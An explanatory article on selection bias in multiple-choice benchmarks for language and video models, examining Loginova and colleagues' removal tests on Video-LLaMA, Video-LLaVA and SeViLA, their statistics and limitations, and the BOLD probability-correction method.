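# Testing for answer bias by removing parts of multiple-choice questions

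## The parts of a multiple-choice item and the ways a model can favour an option

Multiple-choice questions are among the most common ways to measure what a language model can do. They are easy to mark, and the score is easy to understand, since it is the share of questions the model got right. But the score measures ability only if the model chooses options for their content. Many models favour certain options regardless of content, such as the second in the list or whichever is labelled A. Researchers call this selection bias. One way to test for it is to delete enough of each question that the model should have no basis for choosing, then count which options it picks. Interpreting the count is harder, because the remaining parts can still reveal the correct answer.

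### One item, taken apart

Video-MME is a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos. To build it, Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) collected 900 YouTube videos, from 11 seconds to an hour long, and wrote three four-option questions about each. One question is "How many national flags appear in the video?" The options are 3, 5, 2 and 4, in that order, and the correct answer is 4.

The whole task is called an item, and it has four parts: the context, the question, the option texts and the option IDs. The context here is the video. In other tests it is an image or a passage of text, and some tests have none. The option texts here are four numbers. Each has a label in front of it, its option ID, which is usually A, B, C or D. In *Addressing Blind Guessing*, the first study devoted to selection bias in video models, Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) used a0, a1, a2 and a3 instead,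 hoping that models would be less biased by less common labels.

The correct ID for the flags item is therefore a3. The answer key for a set of items is the list of their correct IDs, and it is balanced when each ID is correct equally often. Video-MME's key is nearly balanced, with A correct for 25.1% of the items, B for 27.2%, C for 25.3% and D for 22.4%. Loginova and colleagues balanced it fully, so that each ID was correct for 675 of the 2,700 items. The chance level for four options is 25%, which is the average score from uniform random guessing, whatever the key. A model that always answers B would get 27.2% on the original key and 25% on the balanced one.

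### Reading an answer from a model

A language model computes the probability that each token it knows (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) comes next. An experimenter can read the model's answer from these probabilities by taking the ID token with the highest one, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* for the open models among the 20 they tested. The experimenter can also let the model write and look for an option in the text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had to do this with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, because its interface did not provide probabilities, and they compared the first token it wrote with the correct ID.

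A model asked for an option ID does not always give a valid one. Loginova and colleagues tested three video models, including Video-LLaMA, which was built for conversation and sometimes repeated the question, described the video or offered help instead. They gave it up to thirty attempts per item, but in some versions of Video-MME, 7 to 8% of items still had no usable answer. A second model, Video-LLaVA, occasionally replied "A" when no option had that label.

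The method of picking an answer also affects how large a bias looks. Suppose a model gives the four IDs of the flags item probabilities of 0.24, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.23, and gives the same four numbers on every other item. If the experimenter always takes the highest probability, a1 gets 100% of the answers. If the software instead draws answers at random in proportion to the same probabilities, a1 gets about 28%. Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA drew their answers at random in this way, while SeViLA took the highest probability and, in a tie, the first option in the list. Under SeViLA's method, a model that gives every option the same probability can therefore appear to favour a0.

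### Place, label or text

Suppose a model answers a1, "5", to the flags item. It may have miscounted, or it may have a position bias towards the second place in the list, in which case it would answer "2" if the options were in reverse order. It may also have a token bias, which favours a particular label. If the labels B, D, A and C were put in front of 3, 5, 2 and 4, a model that favours "A" would answer "2", even though that option is third. In an ordinary list the first option is always A and the second always B, so the two biases can't be told apart.

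Zheng and colleagues separated token bias from position bias with two changes to the prompt. Shuffling the option IDs keeps token bias but breaks its link with position. Removing the IDs and having the model answer with the text of its chosen option leaves only position bias. To measure bias, they calculated the model's accuracy on the items whose correct answer had each ID, then took the standard deviation of these accuracies. A model that is equally accurate wherever the correct answer appears would score zero. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 5.5 percentage points with the usual IDs, 5.1 with shuffled IDs and 1.0 with none. On the science questions of ARC, the figures were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6.

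They concluded that token bias is a main cause of selection bias, which fits these numbers well but fits other models less well. Without IDs, llama-30B and falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on the same two tests. The design also complicates the results for the open models, because removing the IDs meant comparing the probabilities of whole option texts, so the prompt and the method of reading the answer changed together. Position bias seems to be real but irregular, and it depends on the model and the test.

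In the video experiments, the label a1 always came second, so a preference for it could be a preference for either the label or the position. The unusual labels did not help with SeViLA anyway, because it converts any IDs it receives to A, B, C, D and E internally.

A model can also favour an option for its text. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, call such preferences individual priors. For example, a model might rate "Albert Einstein" as a likely answer without seeing the question. This kind of preference stays with the text when the options are reordered. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) found preferences for particular numbers. It showed sixteen video models 2,600 artificial clips of cubes or spheres and asked how many there were, with no options to choose from. The true counts covered 26 values between 5 and 50, each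 equally often. About 80% of LLaVA-Video-7B's answers were 20, 30, 50, 12 or 10. It was right on 95% of the clips with 20 objects and on none with 40, a number it never gave. Newer and larger models spread their answers more widely but still favoured some numbers. GPT-5.4 answered 39 far more often than any neighbouring number, and tended to avoid 30.

A preference for small, common numbers can help a model answer correctly. Chapus and colleagues found that the median correct answer to Video-MME's counting questions is 4, and that the three most common values cover more than half of the questions. A model that has never seen the flags video therefore has some reason to choose such a number, but it is hard to see a similar reason for choosing whichever option is listed second.

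### What a lean does to the score

A model that always picks the second option scores 25% on a four-option test with a balanced answer key. If the second option is correct for 40% of the items, the same model scores 40% with no change in its ability.

Most models know some answers, so take one that knows a fraction k of them and guesses on the rest. Write b₁ to b₄ for the shares of its guesses that go to each option, and s₁ to s₄ for the shares of the key. Its expected accuracy is

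k + (1 − k)(b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄).

On a balanced key, every s is a quarter and the b's add up to one, so the bracket comes to 0.25 however lopsided the guessing is. With k at 0.4, the model scores 55%. If all its guesses go to the second option, it scores 64% on a key with 40% of the correct answers there, and 46% on a key with 10% there. Biased guessing therefore doesn't change the average score on a balanced key, which means that score alone can't reveal the bias.

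One way to test whether a model favours a particular option is to move every correct answer to the same position, and repeat this for each of the four positions. Zheng and colleagues did this with MMLU, and Loginova and colleagues did it with Video-MME. A model with no preference would score about the same in all four arrangements.

| Model and test | Usual key | All correct in 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
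|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B, MMLU | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, MMLU | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| Video-LLaMA, Video-MME | 32.7% | 27.2% | 61.0% | 37.9% | 4.6% |

When all the correct answers are placed under A, llama-30B scores higher than gpt-3.5-turbo, which leads by 14 points with the usual answer key. On 1,000 MMLU items with correct answers spread evenly across the four letters, llama-30B picked A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%, which is consistent with its gain when every answer is A.

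Video-LLaMA's row also shows that the formula above understates the effect of bias. If the model knew some answers and guessed the others, it would get the known ones right in every arrangement, so it could know at most the 4.6% it scored in the last column. Adding a quarter of the remainder for guesses gives a maximum of 28.5% on the balanced key, but the model scored 32.7%. Its lean must therefore affect more than guesses, overriding some answers that the model would get right if they stood elsewhere. Such bias can lower a score even on a balanced key.

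Shuffling the options easily avoids an uneven key. But language models now write many test items, and Tang, Duan and Cai (May 2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* that they place the correct answers unevenly. Ten language models wrote questions on school subjects and news articles, and five vision-language models wrote questions about images. Llama models tended to put the correct answer under A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under B, and Gemini models under B and C. Almost all the models put too few correct answers under D. On the school subjects, all ten models' counts differed significantly from an even split (chi-square test). The unevenness score for Gemini 3 Pro implies that at least one letter held more than 40% of its correct answers, so the lopsided key in the example is realistic.

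Tang and colleagues also tried remedies. Instructing the model to balance the answers helped, mostly with larger models and those that reason before answering. Removing the IDs moved correct answers further towards the first position. Unless someone reshuffles a test with unbalanced answers, a model's score on it rises or falls depending on whether the model favours the same letter as the test's writer.

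### Emptying the item

A model's score on complete items reflects both what it knows and which options it favours. The removal test tries to isolate the second. For the flags item, Loginova and colleagues either replace the video with black frames, drop the question and show the video with the options 3, 5, 2 and 4, or keep the video and question and blank out the four numbers. They reason that each removal makes the item ill-defined, because what remains does not single out one correct option. Over thousands of such items, a fair model should pick every ID about equally often. If a model picks a1 half the time, the excess over a quarter counts as bias.

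Researchers had been deleting parts of the input for years before this, but for a different purpose. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), an early paper on answering questions about images, includes a version of its model that was given no image. Its accuracy was 17.15%, against 19.43% for the best model with images. People who had to guess without the image managed 7.86%. In *VQA* (2015), a much larger collection of image questions, each multiple-choice question had eighteen candidate answers. Models given only the question answered between 53.7% and 55.9% correctly, and the best model with the image answered 62.7% correctly.

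Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced this to regularities in the questions. In that collection, "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions that began "How many", and "yes" to nearly all that began "Is there a clock". They pointed out that making all answers equally common across the dataset would not help, since the opening words of a question would still predict its answer. So for each question they looked for a second, similar image with a different answer. A question-only model trained on the old collection scored 48.2% on that collection and 41.4% on the new one.

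Researchers have also applied this idea to natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone. It beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, one of the largest, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for the baseline. Some hypotheses contained words that appeared almost only with one label, so the model could predict the label without the premise. Hypothesis-only models are still in use, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). Balepur and colleagues adapted the approach to large language models, which they prompted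 instead of training a model for the purpose.

All these partial-input tests measured accuracy, but not how the answers were distributed across positions or labels. Accuracy above the baseline was evidence about the dataset, because it suggested that the part left in place contained cues to the answer. The removal test is based on nearly the opposite premise, that the remaining parts give no reason to prefer any option, so an uneven distribution of answers is treated as evidence about the model.

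To guard against one such leak in Video-MME, Fu and colleagues gave the questions without the videos to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and removed or revised those it could answer from the text. This offers some protection when the video is removed, at least against cues that this model could use. The check did not test how much the four options reveal when the question is removed.

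## Video questions with the frames, the question or the answer texts removed

Loginova and colleagues first posted their study in 2024 and presented it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025. When the frames, the question or the answer texts were removed, the three models usually still chose some options far more often than others, and the researchers concluded that the models were biased. Two other results complicate this conclusion: the models could still answer some of the items with parts removed, and a model's most frequent choice often depended on which part was missing.

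### Well-defined and ill-defined items

Loginova and colleagues divide an item into non-overlapping parts, which are the video, the question and the answer options. They call an item well-defined if it has a correct answer, and they assume that every item in their datasets starts out well-defined. An item that loses a key part becomes ill-defined. They write this as P(T) = 1 for a complete item T and P(T̂) = 0 for the same item with a part missing. Loginova's doctoral thesis, *Language-Grounded Post-Completion Mistake Detection in Procedural Videos* (2026), which includes the same experiments, gives the more concrete condition that the video, question and options must together point to one correct option.

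The researchers claim that a model that is "both reasonable and unbiased" will pick an option ID at random if the video frames are replaced with black ones, the question is left empty, or the option IDs are shown without their text.

1. A complete item has one correct option, and identifying it takes the video, the question and the option texts together.
2. If any of these parts is missing, the rest does not single out a correct option.
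3. A reasonable and unbiased model that can't identify the correct option picks an ID at random, with the same probability for each.
4. Over many emptied items, such a model therefore chooses every ID about equally often.
5. The tested models do not choose every ID about equally often.
6. So the tested models are biased (or unreasonable).

The researchers also based a correction method, BOLD, on these results. It further assumes that the preferences a model shows on items with parts removed also affect its answers to complete items. The researchers expect the preferences to be the same in both cases but easier to see when parts are removed.

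The argument's weak point is that a model can have a reason to prefer one option even when the remaining parts of the item do not single one out. In one item from NExT-QA, a dataset in the study, the question is how a boy made music from the piano. The options include "press piano keys", "spread his arms out" and "press the handles", so a sensible choice doesn't require the video. In an item from another dataset, the Perception Test, the question is whether a hidden object moved while it was out of sight, and the options are "no", "I don't know" and "yes". For a model given only black frames, "I don't know" is the right answer.

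Loginova and colleagues list conditions that a test should meet for their method to work. No option should look more likely because of how it is presented, and the options should be independent of each other. All questions should be equally difficult, and no wrong option should be logically better or worse than the others. These conditions are hard to meet, and the "I don't know" item fails the last one. Loginova also describes the video, question and options as three independent channels, which they rarely are. Whoever writes a question and its correct answer usually has the same scene in mind for both, so each part carries some information about the others.

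Models were still prompted for the ID of the correct answer when the question or the option texts were missing, so they had no accepted way to reply that something was missing.

### Three models, four datasets and eleven changes

All three models date from 2023, so the results come from an early generation of video models. Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA each connect a visual encoder to a language model, and the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter versions. Both models receive eight frames, spaced evenly through the video.

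*Self-Chained Image-Language Model for Video Localization and Question Answering* (Yu, Cho and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeViLA, which uses two adapted versions of an image-language model called BLIP-2. The Localizer estimates whether each of 32 frames contains the details needed to answer the question, and the Answerer chooses an option using the four highest-scoring frames. The Localizer's prompt includes the question and the options, so removing either can also change which frames the Answerer receives.

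Loginova and colleagues tested the models on four datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Videos | Options per item | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 8,564 | 1,000 | 5 | Why or how something happened, or what came before or after it |
| STAR | 7,098 | 914 | 4 | What a person did, will do next or is able to do |
| Perception Test | 7,656 | 3,926 | 3 | What changed, how many objects appeared, what is being prepared |
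| Video-MME | 2,700 | 900 | 4 | Counting, reading text, order of events |

The answer keys are all close to even. In NExT-QA, for instance, each ID is correct for between 19.5% and 20.6% of the items.

The datasets differ in how well they prevent guessing. NExT-QA chose its wrong options from 50 candidates, excluding those too similar to the correct answer, and acknowledges that this sometimes lets a model answer without the video. STAR used a program to generate its questions and answers, and controlled the combinations of verbs and nouns so that common pairings would not give the answer away. About 15% of the Perception Test items in the study are yes-or-no questions, to which Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA often replied "yes" or "no" instead of naming an option.

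The researchers changed the items in eleven ways, including the three removals. They also tried showing only the frames that contained the answer, rather than black frames, and having another language model reword the question, rather than emptying it. For the remaining changes, they shuffled the options, moved every correct answer to the same place (with or without shuffling the rest), made all the options identical, made all of them correct, or added an empty option at the end.

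### What the models chose

The table shows each option's share of the answers for three model-dataset pairs. The researchers reason that an unbiased model would choose each option about 25% of the time on items with the frames, question or answer texts removed. Video-LLaMA's percentages exclude replies with no usable ID.

| Model and dataset | Version of the items | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
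| Video-LLaVA, STAR | Complete | 12.8% | 66.9% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| | Black frames | 10.0% | 67.2% | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| | No question | 42.4% | 52.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| | No answer texts | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Video-LLaMA, Video-MME | Complete | 17.9% | 50.8% | 28.6% | 2.6% |
| | Black frames | 7.0% | 59.8% | 31.3% | 1.9% |
| | No question | 29.9% | 46.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| | No answer texts | 17.1% | 28.1% | 52.5% | 2.3% |
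| SeViLA, Video-MME | Complete | 33.7% | 21.9% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| | Black frames | 33.8% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 24.6% |
| | No question | 32.4% | 19.4% | 21.1% | 27.0% |
| | No answer texts | 26.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 70.6% |

Video-LLaVA's results fit the researchers' account best. Without the answer texts, it chose a1 on 7,033 of the 7,098 STAR items. On NExT-QA, removing them raised a1's share from 43.6% to 88.6%. Because Video-LLaVA's answers were sampled at random from its output probabilities, it must have assigned a1 nearly all of the probability on the STAR items without answer texts. Nothing in a bare list of IDs could make a1 a better answer than a2, so this preference is hard to explain except as selection bias.

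SeViLA also favoured one option on the bare lists of IDs, in its case the last. It chose the last ID on 75.7% of NExT-QA items, 87.1% of Perception Test items and 70.6% of Video-MME items. These percentages are a poor measure of how strong the preference was, because SeViLA always selects the most probable option, however small its lead.

The option Video-LLaMA chose most often depended on which part was removed. On Video-MME, it was a1 with black frames or no question, and a2 with no answer texts. On the Perception Test, a1 made up 69.5% of its answers to complete items and 73.7% with black frames, but only 50.0% without the question. Without the answer texts, a1 made up 37.9%, slightly less than a0. Loginova and colleagues conclude that the bias is "consistently more pronounced" when a part is missing. Many of their results support this, but on the Perception Test, removing the question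 or the answer texts made Video-LLaMA's answers more even.

These disagreements matter if the emptied items are supposed to reveal preferences that also affect complete items. The experiments that moved every correct answer to the same position can test whether they do. On Video-MME, SeViLA scored 47.1% with the correct answers first, 36.2% with them second, 36.7% third and 39.3% fourth. This matches its answers to black frames, where it chose a0 most often, but not its answers to the bare lists, which suggested that it would do best by a wide margin with the correct answers fourth. Video-LLaMA's answers to the bare lists also failed to predict its best position. It chose the third option most often on those lists, but did best on Video-MME when the correct answers were second.

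Removing the answer texts leaves a model with the least basis for preferring any option, but it predicted these two models' preferences on complete items poorly. Black frames predicted those preferences better, although they often leave the model with some basis for an answer.

The researchers also shuffled the options of complete items. Each model's distribution of answers stayed much the same, which they take as a sign that the models rely heavily on position rather than content. But a model that answered every question correctly would also keep the same distribution, because the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions both before and after shuffling. Moving all the correct answers to one position gives better evidence. Video-LLaVA scored 81.7% on NExT-QA when they were all at a1 and 34.9% when they were all at a0.

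### Could the unevenness be chance?

A model that guesses at random will not choose every option equally often, so it helps to know how large a gap chance can produce. For example, SeViLA's answers to Video-MME with black frames look fairly even. It chose a0 912 times, a1 569 times, a2 555 times and a3 664 times.

A model that picks at random from four options on 2,700 items will pick each option 2,700 × 0.25 = 675 times on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically is from 675, is √(2,700 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 22.5. About 95% of the time, the count for a given option will be within two standard deviations of 675, or between 630 and 720.

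The count for a3 is inside that range. But the count for a0 is 237 above the expected 675, or 10.5 standard deviations, and the counts for a1 and a2 are 4.7 and 5.3 standard deviations below it. A chi-square test squares each of the four gaps, divides each square by 675 and adds the results. The total is about 121. Random guessing would produce a total above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so chance can be ruled out.

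With this many items, though, even a preference of less than two percentage points would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. The gap for a0 is nearly nine points, which is modest compared with Video-LLaVA's preference for a1 but still large enough to affect scores on an unbalanced test.

The calculation treats the items as independent. That is only roughly true, since Video-MME has three questions about each video, but the shared video should matter little when the frames are black. A more serious complication is that SeViLA was not purely guessing. It answered 773 of these items correctly, which is 4.4 standard deviations above the 675 expected from random guessing, so the questions and options must have contained some useful cues.

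### Correct answers to items that should have none

If the emptied items gave no basis for an answer, models would score close to chance on them. Often they scored well above it.

| Dataset and chance level | Model | Complete | Black frames | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, 20% | Video-LLaMA | 44.8% | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| | Video-LLaVA | 50.0% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| | SeViLA | 63.8% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
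| STAR, 25% | Video-LLaMA | 36.6% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| | Video-LLaVA | 34.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |
| Perception Test, 33.3% | Video-LLaMA | 41.6% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
| | SeViLA | 45.3% | 36.1% | 41.0% |
| Video-MME, 25% | Video-LLaMA | 32.7% | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| | SeViLA | 39.9% | 28.6% | 37.8% |

With black frames, SeViLA spread its NExT-QA answers almost evenly over the five options, as the researchers expect of an unbiased model. Yet 45.8% of those answers were correct, more than twice the chance level. If it could answer a fraction k of the items and guessed the rest at random, then k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.458, so k is about 0.32. It therefore did as well as a model that can answer about a third of the items without seeing the video and guesses the rest. For items without a question, the same calculation gives about 40%. An even spread of answers therefore doesn't prove that a model is guessing at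 random.

STAR's items came much closer to the definition of ill-defined. With black frames, Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA scored only one or two points above chance, so the questions and options alone gave these models little help. Yet Video-LLaMA chose a1 on 52.4% of the items and Video-LLaVA on 67.2%. This is some of the study's best evidence of selection bias, because neither model seems to have had much other basis for choosing an answer.

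Removing the question often made surprisingly little difference. Video-LLaMA lost about one percentage point or less on STAR, the Perception Test and Video-MME. One likely reason is that the video and the options are often enough to identify the answer. For example, a STAR item asks which object a person took and offers the options box, pillow, blanket and bag. If the video shows someone carrying a blanket, "the blanket" is probably correct whatever the question was. But Video-LLaMA may also have made little use of the questions even when it had them, since its scores on the complete versions of these three datasets were only 8 to 12 points above chance.

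### Identical options and an extra blank

Another way to deal with leftover cues is to make all the options identical. The video, question and option texts are all still present, but nothing in them can favour one option over another. For the Video-MME item about national flags, the researchers made versions in which every option was 3, every option was 5, and so on. In a separate setting, every option was the correct answer.

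The models' choices were still very uneven. On STAR, Video-LLaVA chose a1 about 93% of the time when the options were identical and 94.5% of the time when all were correct. On Video-MME, when the options were identical, SeViLA chose a0 about 60% of the time and a3 about 30%, and rarely chose the two in the middle. When all the options were correct, a0's share rose to 68.1%.

SeViLA therefore preferred the first option when the answer texts were the same and the last when they were blank, though the options did not differ in either case. The preference seems to depend on the form of the item, so it is difficult to treat it as a fixed property of the model that any emptied item would reveal.

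Video-LLaMA's preference also changed with the text it saw. On NExT-QA, it chose a0 about 43% of the time and a1 about 46% when the options were identical. When they were all correct, it chose a0 63.2% of the time. Perhaps the model was more likely to settle on the first option when that option answered the question. That would be reasonable, since a model need not pick at random when every choice is right.

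A different kind of test adds an empty option to the end of a complete item. The correct answer is still there, so a good model should not choose the blank. SeViLA chose it on 43.1% of Perception Test items, and its accuracy fell from 45.3% to 29.0%. On Video-MME, it chose the blank on 21.1% of items, and its accuracy fell from 39.9% to 32.4%. Loginova and colleagues suggest that SeViLA may have learned to expect a fixed number of options. The result also fits its preference for the last option on bare lists.

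The other two models rarely chose the blank. Video-LLaVA did so on 3.1% of Perception Test items, and Video-LLaMA on about 1% or less of each dataset. But the blank changed their choices among the real options, as seen in how often they chose the last one.

| Model and dataset | Last real option | Usual list | With a blank after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA, NExT-QA | a4 | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| Video-LLaMA, STAR | a3 | 1.6% | 9.9% |
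| Video-LLaVA, NExT-QA | a4 | 18.2% | 30.8% |
| Video-LLaVA, STAR | a3 | 8.3% | 21.7% |

In each case the option kept its text, its label and its distance from the start of the list, but it was no longer last. This suggests that much of the apparent bias against a3 or a4 was a bias against the end of the list, which is position bias rather than token bias. The researchers similarly suspected that options near the end of the prompt have a lower probability. The Video-LLaMA result calls for some caution because the model gave no usable answer to 10% of the STAR items with a blank. Video-LLaVA had no such problem on these two datasets, and it showed an equally clear change.

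### SeViLA's software and some doubtful rows

Some of SeViLA's results reflect how its software works. One example is its conversion of the labels to letters. Another comes from a side experiment in which Loginova and colleagues moved all the answers to options G to K and left A to F blank. The results were identical to those for items with no answer texts, so the model evidently did not use any option after F.

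The software returns the first option when there is a tie or when its calculation fails to produce valid probabilities. The researchers found 22 such failures on NExT-QA. Failures on that scale are far too rare to explain the 237 extra choices of a0 on Video-MME with black frames.

The rule for ties also creates a problem for the definition of an unbiased model. Loginova's thesis says that an ideal model would give every option of an ill-defined item the same probability, while the earlier paper says that it would choose an ID at random. If SeViLA gave all the options exactly equal probabilities, it would meet the thesis's standard but fail the paper's, because its software would answer a0 every time.

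Loginova and colleagues also suspected that SeViLA's developers had fine-tuned it on NExT-QA and STAR, because it did unusually well on both datasets and both came out before the model. Yu and colleagues did make fine-tuned versions, which scored 73.8% on NExT-QA and 64.9% on STAR. SeViLA scored 63.8% and 46.3% in the bias study, so Loginova and colleagues probably used a version without that training. If so, its 45.8% on NExT-QA with black frames is more likely to come from cues in the questions and options than from memorised answers.

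A few rows in the study's detailed results look like mistakes. For SeViLA on STAR, the row for black frames has the same counts and accuracy as the row for complete items. This match is very unlikely to be genuine, because removing the video lowered SeViLA's accuracy by at least nine percentage points on each of the other datasets. Either someone copied the wrong row or the model received the real frames. Either way, the study has no usable evidence about SeViLA on STAR without the video.

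Some other results are odd. After the researchers shuffled the options in NExT-QA, Video-LLaVA never chose a4 in 8,564 items, though it had chosen it 1,562 times before. Its results on the Perception Test with every correct answer at a2 are almost identical to those with every correct answer at a0. The main results list Video-LLaMA's accuracy on NExT-QA as 40.9%, but that is its F1 score. The detailed results put its accuracy at 44.8%.

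Another row contradicts the researchers' statement that rewording the questions changed the distribution of answers little. On Video-MME, Video-LLaMA chose a0 for 50.7% of the reworded questions, up from 17.9%, while its accuracy hardly changed. This could be another mistake, or the model's preference may be that sensitive to wording. None of these problems affects Video-LLaVA's large preference for a1 on bare lists, but they are a reason not to rely on any single row.

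### The researchers' own reservations

Loginova and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time may not reveal every component of a model's bias. They also note that they studied only three models and four datasets, and that they tested their correction mainly on the original items because running it on every modified version would have taken a lot of computation.

They also name the two assumptions the method depends on most. The first is that a model without enough direct information falls back on indirect cues, and that this shows up as selection bias. SeViLA's results on NExT-QA pose a clear difficulty for this assumption, because the model used the remaining cues to find correct answers and spread its choices almost evenly. The second is that answers should be spread evenly across the options when there is no prior information. The researchers accept that this baseline could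 mislead if the data or the task makes some options more likely than others.

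## Correcting answers with the preferences measured on emptied items

Loginova and colleagues developed BOLD (Bias Optimisation Leveraging Decomposition) to correct a model's answers to complete items. It adjusts the model's output probabilities without retraining the model. BOLD improved the accuracy of Video-LLaVA and, to a lesser degree, Video-LLaMA, but it barely affected SeViLA. Similar methods for image models correct each question separately, which is more likely to remove real evidence along with the bias.

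### Dividing by the prior

The researchers treat the probability that a model gives an option as the product of two parts. The prior is the probability the option would get before the content of the item has any influence. The debiased probability reflects the content alone. For each option,

observed probability = prior × debiased probability ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the options add up to one. PriDe, an earlier method that Zheng and colleagues based on reordering the options, also separates out a prior.

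On a complete item, an experimenter sees only the observed probability and can't tell the two parts apart. On an emptied item, Loginova and colleagues assume that the content gives no reason to prefer any option. The debiased probability is then the same for every option, so it makes no difference to their relative probabilities, and the model's output is the prior itself. The correction has five steps:

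1. Take a sample of the items in a dataset. The main results use half of them.
2. Run the model on each sampled item with black frames, with no question and with no answer texts, and record the probability of each option.
3. For each item, add up the three probabilities of each option. Turn the sums into a prior with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each sum and divides the results by their total.
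4. Average these priors over the sample to get one global prior for the whole dataset.
5. On every complete item, divide the probability of each option by its global prior, then rescale the results to add up to one.

The table shows a worked example with Video-LLaVA on STAR. The first three rows give the shares of its answers on the emptied items. These shares are a reasonable substitute for the probabilities that BOLD uses because Video-LLaVA draws its answers at random in proportion to its probabilities. The item in the last two rows is invented.

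| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frames | 0.100 | 0.672 | 0.148 | 0.080 |
| No question | 0.424 | 0.528 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| No answer texts | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sum | 0.533 | 2.191 | 0.175 | 0.100 |
| Prior after softmax | 0.132 | 0.691 | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Complete item, before correction | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Complete item, after correction | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

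The correction changes the answer from a1 to a2. Before the correction, a1 is clearly ahead at 45%, but this is below its prior of 69%, so the content of the item seems to have counted against it. The 25% for a2 is nearly three times its prior.

### What the softmax does to the prior

Softmax normally converts scores of any size into probabilities. Here the inputs are sums of probabilities, which can only lie between 0 and 3, so the resulting prior is flatter. A plain average of the three removals would give a1 about 22 times the prior of a3, but the softmax gives it only eight times as much. Even if a model chose the same option every time in all three conditions, that option's prior would be e³, or about 20, times that of any other. With four options, that is 87% against 4.3% for each of the rest.

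The flattening is useful in practice because the softmax keeps every prior well above zero, so the division is always possible. Without the answer texts, Video-LLaVA never chose a2 in 7,098 items, so its prior for a2 would otherwise be zero.

It also means the prior can understate a strong preference. Video-LLaMA chose a3 on only 2.6% of the complete Video-MME items. The same calculation from its answer shares gives a3 a prior of about 11%, so dividing by that prior would only partly correct the model's bias against a3.

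For Video-LLaVA on STAR, the flattened prior happens to be close to how often the model picks each option on complete items. Dividing by those frequencies would have made nearly the same correction without emptying any items. An improvement on STAR is therefore weak evidence that emptied items reveal a bias that complete items don't show.

SeViLA's answer shares on emptied Video-MME items give a prior of about 0.28, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.38 for a0 to a3. Correcting with this prior would penalise a3 most, although the model favours a0 on complete items. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because SeViLA's answer shares can be far more lopsided than its probabilities.

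### Three measures of bias

To test whether BOLD reduced the bias, Loginova and colleagues calculated three measures for each option, then took the standard deviation of each measure across the options. A large standard deviation means that the model treats the options unequally.

Recall for a1 is the model's accuracy on the items whose correct answer is a1, so the spread of recall is the same measure that Zheng and colleagues used for text models. A model that always answered a1 on a four-option test would have a spread of about 43 percentage points. A perfect model would have a spread of zero, but so would a model that was right exactly a quarter of the time on every option, so the spread doesn't measure overall accuracy.

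The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is high only if both are high. Precision for a1 is the share of the model's a1 answers that were correct. The spread of F1 can hide a bias, because a model that chooses an option too often tends to have high recall and low precision for it. On NExT-QA, Video-LLaVA's spread was 16.3 points for recall but only 3.3 for F1.

The third measure uses the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Unlike recall and F1, this distance depends on the answer probabilities, so it can change even when the chosen option stays the same.

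### How much the correction helped

The table shows some of the results with half of each dataset as the sample. Weighted_BOLD is an extended version that weights the three removals differently.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, uncorrected | BOLD | Weighted_BOLD | Spread of recall, uncorrected | Weighted_BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, NExT-QA | 49.95% | 51.81% | 52.15% | 16.3 | 12.7 |
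| Video-LLaVA, STAR | 34.77% | 37.21% | 37.53% | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| Video-LLaVA, Video-MME | 34.30% | 34.70% | 34.63% | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Video-LLaMA, STAR | 36.52% | 37.19% | 37.34% | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| Video-LLaMA, Video-MME | 32.05% | 32.73% | 32.20% | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| SeViLA, STAR | 46.28% | 46.22% | 46.20% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| SeViLA, Video-MME | 39.85% | 40.19% | 40.04% | 4.7 | 3.8 |

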